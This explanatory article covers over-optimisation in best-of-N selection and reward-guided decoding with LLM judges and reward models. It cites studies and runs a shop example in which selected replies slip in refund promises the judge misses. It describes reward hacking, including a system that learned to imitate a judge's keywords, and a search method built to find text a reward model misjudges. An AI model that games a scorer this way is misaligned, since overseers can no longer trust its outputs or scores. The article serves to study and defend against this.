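|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

As the number of drafts (N) grows, the winning draft's average score rises, but the draft becomes less likely to follow the rule. This is called *over-optimisation*, and ordinary tests of the judge may give little warning of it. Suppose 5% of drafts break the rule but get the highest scores, and another 20% break it and get low scores. The judge's false acceptance rate would be only 20%, but the chance that the winning draft breaks the rule at N = 10 would be 40%.

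Retrying until a draft passes is safer in this respect because the program never compares passing drafts with each other. But if the passing mark is so high that only overrated drafts reach it, this method has the same problem.

Rarer errors are harder to find in advance. If the judge overrates one draft in 1,000 in this way, best-of-50 returns such a draft 5% of the time and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. A test set of 400 ordinary drafts would miss them all about two times in three.

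### The letter of the rule and the judge's mistakes

Tu and colleagues print some odd sentences from their keyword test. Given the words "word", "spray", "paint" and "wall", LLaMA-2-13B-Chat with steering produced "She used a word spray to paint the wall." Ordinary beam search produced "The graffiti artist sprayed a colorful word on the wall." Other steered outputs include "She picked up a piece of air and threw it pumpkins" and a sentence about a woman who "scroll-sunglass-tattooed" her arm. A few examples can't establish how common such sentences are, and greedy decoding produced some nonsense too.

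The score was right about the keywords in "word spray", since all four are there, but the constraint didn't require the sentence to make sense. Only the generator's own probability counted against the nonsense, and a larger λ makes that count for less. An advantage of 0.5 in the judge score makes up for a sentence being 1.6 times less probable under the generator at λ = 1, and about 150 times less probable at λ = 10. This fits Tu and colleagues' warning that a large λ gives the constraint too much weight and hurts performance.

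Selection can therefore fail in two ways. The text can follow a badly worded constraint too literally, as when the shop's program sends "Sorry." to avoid promising a refund. It can also break the constraint in a way the judge misses, as "You won't be out of pocket" might. A person can usually tell which has happened by comparing the winning text with the written rule. A more accurate judge would catch the implied promise but still pass "Sorry.", so the shop would need to add a criterion such as "The reply tells the customer what happens next."

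*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes the second kind of failure in a system that repeatedly altered an AI agent to raise a judge's score. The judge was sensitive to certain keywords. Nothing in the record of earlier changes showed this weakness, but the system found it because imitating the right vocabulary was an easier way to score well than being precise.

The researchers first tried to fix their judges by refining the prompts, but this failed. They adjusted a code-quality judge over six rounds against 54 expert-labelled repositories. In another case, the tuning fitted the judge to the ten examples used for tuning instead of to human judgment in general. The shop could make the same mistake by rewording its rule until the judge handles ten known replies correctly, so it should test the final wording on new replies.

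### Measured declines

Most measurements of over-optimisation use trained reward models instead of prompted judges, probably because scoring thousands of drafts with a small reward model takes little compute. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B write up to 512 answers to each problem and kept the one that a reward model called OASST scored highest. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per problem. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder mathematics, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

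On one problem, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 responses, and on another it ranked a short, correct solution 976th. The long solution also ignored the required answer format. If the grading program accepted only answers in that format, part of the decline may come from badly formatted answers rather than bad reasoning.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) also tested larger reward models, with up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from a single answer to best-of-8,192, with Phi-3-Mini generating the answers.

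| Reward model | Parameters | School mathematics | Mathematics and chemistry exams | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

The reported uncertainty is about 1 point for school mathematics but 4 to 6 points for the other two tests, so the only clear loss is OASST's on school mathematics. The two largest reward models still brought large gains at 8,192 answers. The table doesn't show where each curve peaked, so they may have done even better with fewer answers.

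Huang and colleagues also bound how far best-of-N can fall short of a better way of choosing. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the bound is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $C$ measures how rare good drafts are. If the goal is any compliant draft and one in 20 complies, $C$ is 20. $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary drafts. More drafts shrink the first term because a good one is more likely to be among them. The second term grows because the same average error can be concentrated in a few drafts with very high scores, which best-of-N is more likely to find as N increases. Huang and colleagues prove that results can be this bad on some problems. The N that minimises the bound grows as $(C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, so halving the scorer's error allows about 1.6 times as many drafts.

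### The shape of the curve

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this kind of selection to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily.

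The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too broad. Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of drafts break the rule, the next 9% comply, the next 0.9% break it and the top 0.1% comply. Best-of-N then returns a compliant draft 9% of the time at N = 1, 73% at N = 30, 31% at N = 300 and 95% at N = 3,000. This curve has two turning points. A curve is guaranteed to have at most one only if the relation between score and true quality changes direction no more than once. A shop that finds a peak in a small trial therefore can't be sure it is the only one.

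Khalaf and colleagues tested an artificial case with 60,000 responses to one prompt. The score equalled true quality except among the top few percent, where a higher score meant lower quality. Even when this affected only the top 5%, a well-chosen milder form of selection beat best-of-N by about 10% with about 50 or more drafts. They also trained small reward models to reproduce a larger one's scores. With some of these, quality rose and then fell as selection became stronger. When a small model's scores differed from the larger one's throughout, not selecting worked best.

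Search over partial text has the same problem. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, model each score as true quality plus random error of typical size $\sigma$. If one candidate is better than all the others by $\Delta$, they estimate the largest useful number of candidates as

$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This gives about 3 candidates when the quality gap equals the typical error, 8 when the gap is twice the error and 91 when it is three times the error.

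They then ran beam searches with up to 16 candidate reasoning steps at a time on 5,975 questions. When the score was each generator's own confidence in the text, the widest search lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.9 for Mistral 7B, and barely changed it for Qwen2.5 7B. With a trained scorer of reasoning steps, the same search raised accuracy by 6.2, 8.9 and 3.4 points, respectively.

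The formula gives the point at which the best of the bad candidates can be expected to outscore the good one, but it doesn't fully explain the losses. If every candidate's error comes from the same distribution, the winning score will be too optimistic, but a better candidate is still always more likely to come first than a worse one, so choosing by score beats choosing at random. For accuracy to fall below that of a single draft, the errors have to raise the scores of bad text relative to good text. A generator's confidence could do this by giving higher scores to steps that are easy to predict because they repeat earlier ones.

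### When more drafts keep helping

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found gains that kept growing up to 40 drafts. In best-of-N, the winner falls on average at the top $1/(N+1)$ of the generator's score distribution. That is the top 2.4% for N = 40, the top 0.2% for N = 512 and about the top 0.01% for N = 8,192. Their result therefore shows that their judges' scores were still useful at around the top 2%, but not what would happen with 500 drafts.

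Their setting also favoured steady gains, because the judge had a checklist that the generator lacked and the drafts varied widely in quality. The final grader used the same checklist, so it could have caught many of the judge's mistakes but not a fault in the checklist itself.

Quality is likely to improve steadily if higher-scoring drafts are better even at the top of the range, but to decline if the highest scores come from something else, such as length. Accuracy over all drafts can't distinguish these cases, because the top 0.2% barely affect it.

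A third possibility is that selection barely helps. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tested GPT-5 as a judge choosing among four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its choices achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good responses in general. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs were tied. On a separate set of pairs, asking the judge which response was better raised the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were deliberately easy, though, and comparisons didn't always help as much when the judge chose among four responses.

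Drafts of the same message often differ little, which makes them harder to judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were about 200% more inconsistent when the answers were closer in quality.

### Searching for mistakes on purpose

Selection's tendency to find a scorer's mistakes can be useful before a system goes live. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use token-by-token steering to produce text that a reward model misjudges. To find bad responses with high scores, they start with a generator trained on reversed human preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, the program takes the generator's most probable tokens and picks the token $w$ with the highest value of

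$$r(x, y_{<t}w) + \alpha \log p^-(w \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $p^-$ is the probability under this generator and $\alpha$ controls how much fluency counts. The text should therefore stay bad while its score rises.

The program searches for good responses with low scores by starting with a well-behaved generator and minimising the reward. The printed formula for this search adds the fluency term to the reward, but it should subtract the term, because minimising the sum would favour improbable tokens.

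The researchers tested the search on two sets of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, using Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check that the good responses were still good and the bad ones still bad. The search found good responses that the reward model misjudged more effectively than random changes or prompting a model for variations did, and it found misjudged bad responses about as well. The researchers then searched for variants of 5% of the training pairs, added the misjudged ones with correct labels and retrained the reward model. On average, the retrained model's accuracy fell less when superficial features of the responses changed, and it stayed about as accurate on unaltered text.

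The shop could tell its generator to promise refunds, steer the drafts towards high judge scores, and have staff read the drafts that pass. Staff would learn more about the judge's weaknesses from ten promises found this way than from hundreds of ordinary drafts, though they wouldn't learn how often such promises occur in normal use. Finding these weaknesses early is worthwhile because people can also write text to sway a judge.

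### Selecting less strongly

The easiest remedy is to use fewer drafts or a smaller λ. In the opening example, stopping at four drafts instead of 50 lowers the chance of a promise from 92% to 19%, but leaves fewer drafts to choose from. To find a good N, the shop could generate 50 drafts for each of a few hundred messages and have staff label the winning draft among the first 1, 4, 10 and 50.

A program can also use *soft best-of-N*, which Khalaf and colleagues tested. It draws one of N drafts with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the draft's score, so the highest-scoring draft isn't always chosen. Suppose nine compliant drafts score 0.90 and one that promises a refund scores 0.99. Best-of-N always picks the draft with the promise. Soft best-of-N picks it 21% of the time at λ = 10 and 91% at λ = 50, compared with 10% for a random choice. Khalaf and colleagues' method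 of choosing λ requires true quality scores for a sample of responses, so someone still has to label some text.

Another way to stay close to the generator's distribution is to limit how much selection can raise any draft's probability. If no draft can become more than four times as probable as before, the overrated 5% can make up at most 20% of the replies, however many drafts the program writes. The limit also applies to good drafts, so if only one in 1,000 complies, selection can raise that share to at most 0.4%.

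Huang and colleagues built a sampler with such a limit. With OASST on school mathematics, it gained 0.9%, while best-of-N lost 5.6%. With LLAMA-RM and ARMO-RM, it did about as well as best-of-N or slightly worse. They chose the best setting for the sampler but kept best-of-N at 8,192 answers, so part of the sampler's advantage may come from better tuning.

Yu and colleagues instead penalise unusual text. They train a small network on the generator's ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activations. The network predicts poorly on unusual text, so they subtract its error from the reward. The table shows accuracy at N = 512.

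| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the two harder tests, the program did best when it chose the most typical answer without using the reward. In a separate comparison on school mathematics, a penalty weight of 0.2 raised final accuracy from 71.2% to 72.5%, while a weight of 0.8 raised it to 81.0%.

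This method needs access to the scorer's internals, and typical text doesn't always meet the requirements. If most of the generator's replies promise a refund, a penalty on unusual text favours replies that make this promise. In that case, the shop should first change the generator's prompt.

### More judges

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each of two judges overrates 5% of drafts, their errors are independent, and the program ranks drafts by the lower of the two scores. Both judges then overrate only 0.25% of drafts, so the chance that best-of-50 returns an overrated draft falls from 92% to 12%. If half of each judge's errors are shared, the chance is still 72%. Taking the lower score matters because, in an average, one judge's very high score can outweigh the other's low score.

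*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports improvements of up to 15% from panels of judges. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) had judges pick the best of four responses and found that averaging repeated scores from a single judge and adding explicit criteria brought nearly all the available gain. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) also improved best-of-N selection by using finer scores, repeated evaluations and separate criteria. These steps reduce ties and random variation, but they don't reduce the mistakes a judge makes every time.

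Grading the final text with a different judge can reveal over-optimisation, though it doesn't prevent it. *FastGuide* (2026), which steers text with a small reward model, also reports scores from a separate 72-billion-parameter judge for this purpose. The shop could plot both judges' scores against N and stop raising N where the second judge's scores level off or fall. The second judge should come from a different model family, to reduce self-preference and shared errors. It must also play no part in choosing drafts, so if the program starts using its scores for selection, the shop needs another grader.

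A grader that applies the same rule can't detect that the rule is badly worded. It would pass "Sorry." just as the first judge did, so the shop should also have it check whether the reply is useful to the customer.

### Exact checks and human review

Code can check a word limit or a required link in place of the judge, which eliminates the judge's errors on those requirements. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* argues for such fixed checks because a judge may underweight or ignore written criteria. But code can also perfectly enforce a badly chosen rule, as when a keyword counter would have accepted "She used a word spray to paint the wall." Code can't recognise every promise of a refund either, but it can send a human reviewer any reply that mentions an amount of money or a payment date.

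Human review is the most direct way to enforce a rule like the shop's, but reviewing only borderline scores would miss the overrated drafts, which score highest. Staff should also read a random sample of the selected replies, including those with near-perfect scores. If 40% of selected replies promise a refund, as in the opening example at N = 10, a sample of ten will almost certainly include one. If only 1% do, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including one, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance.
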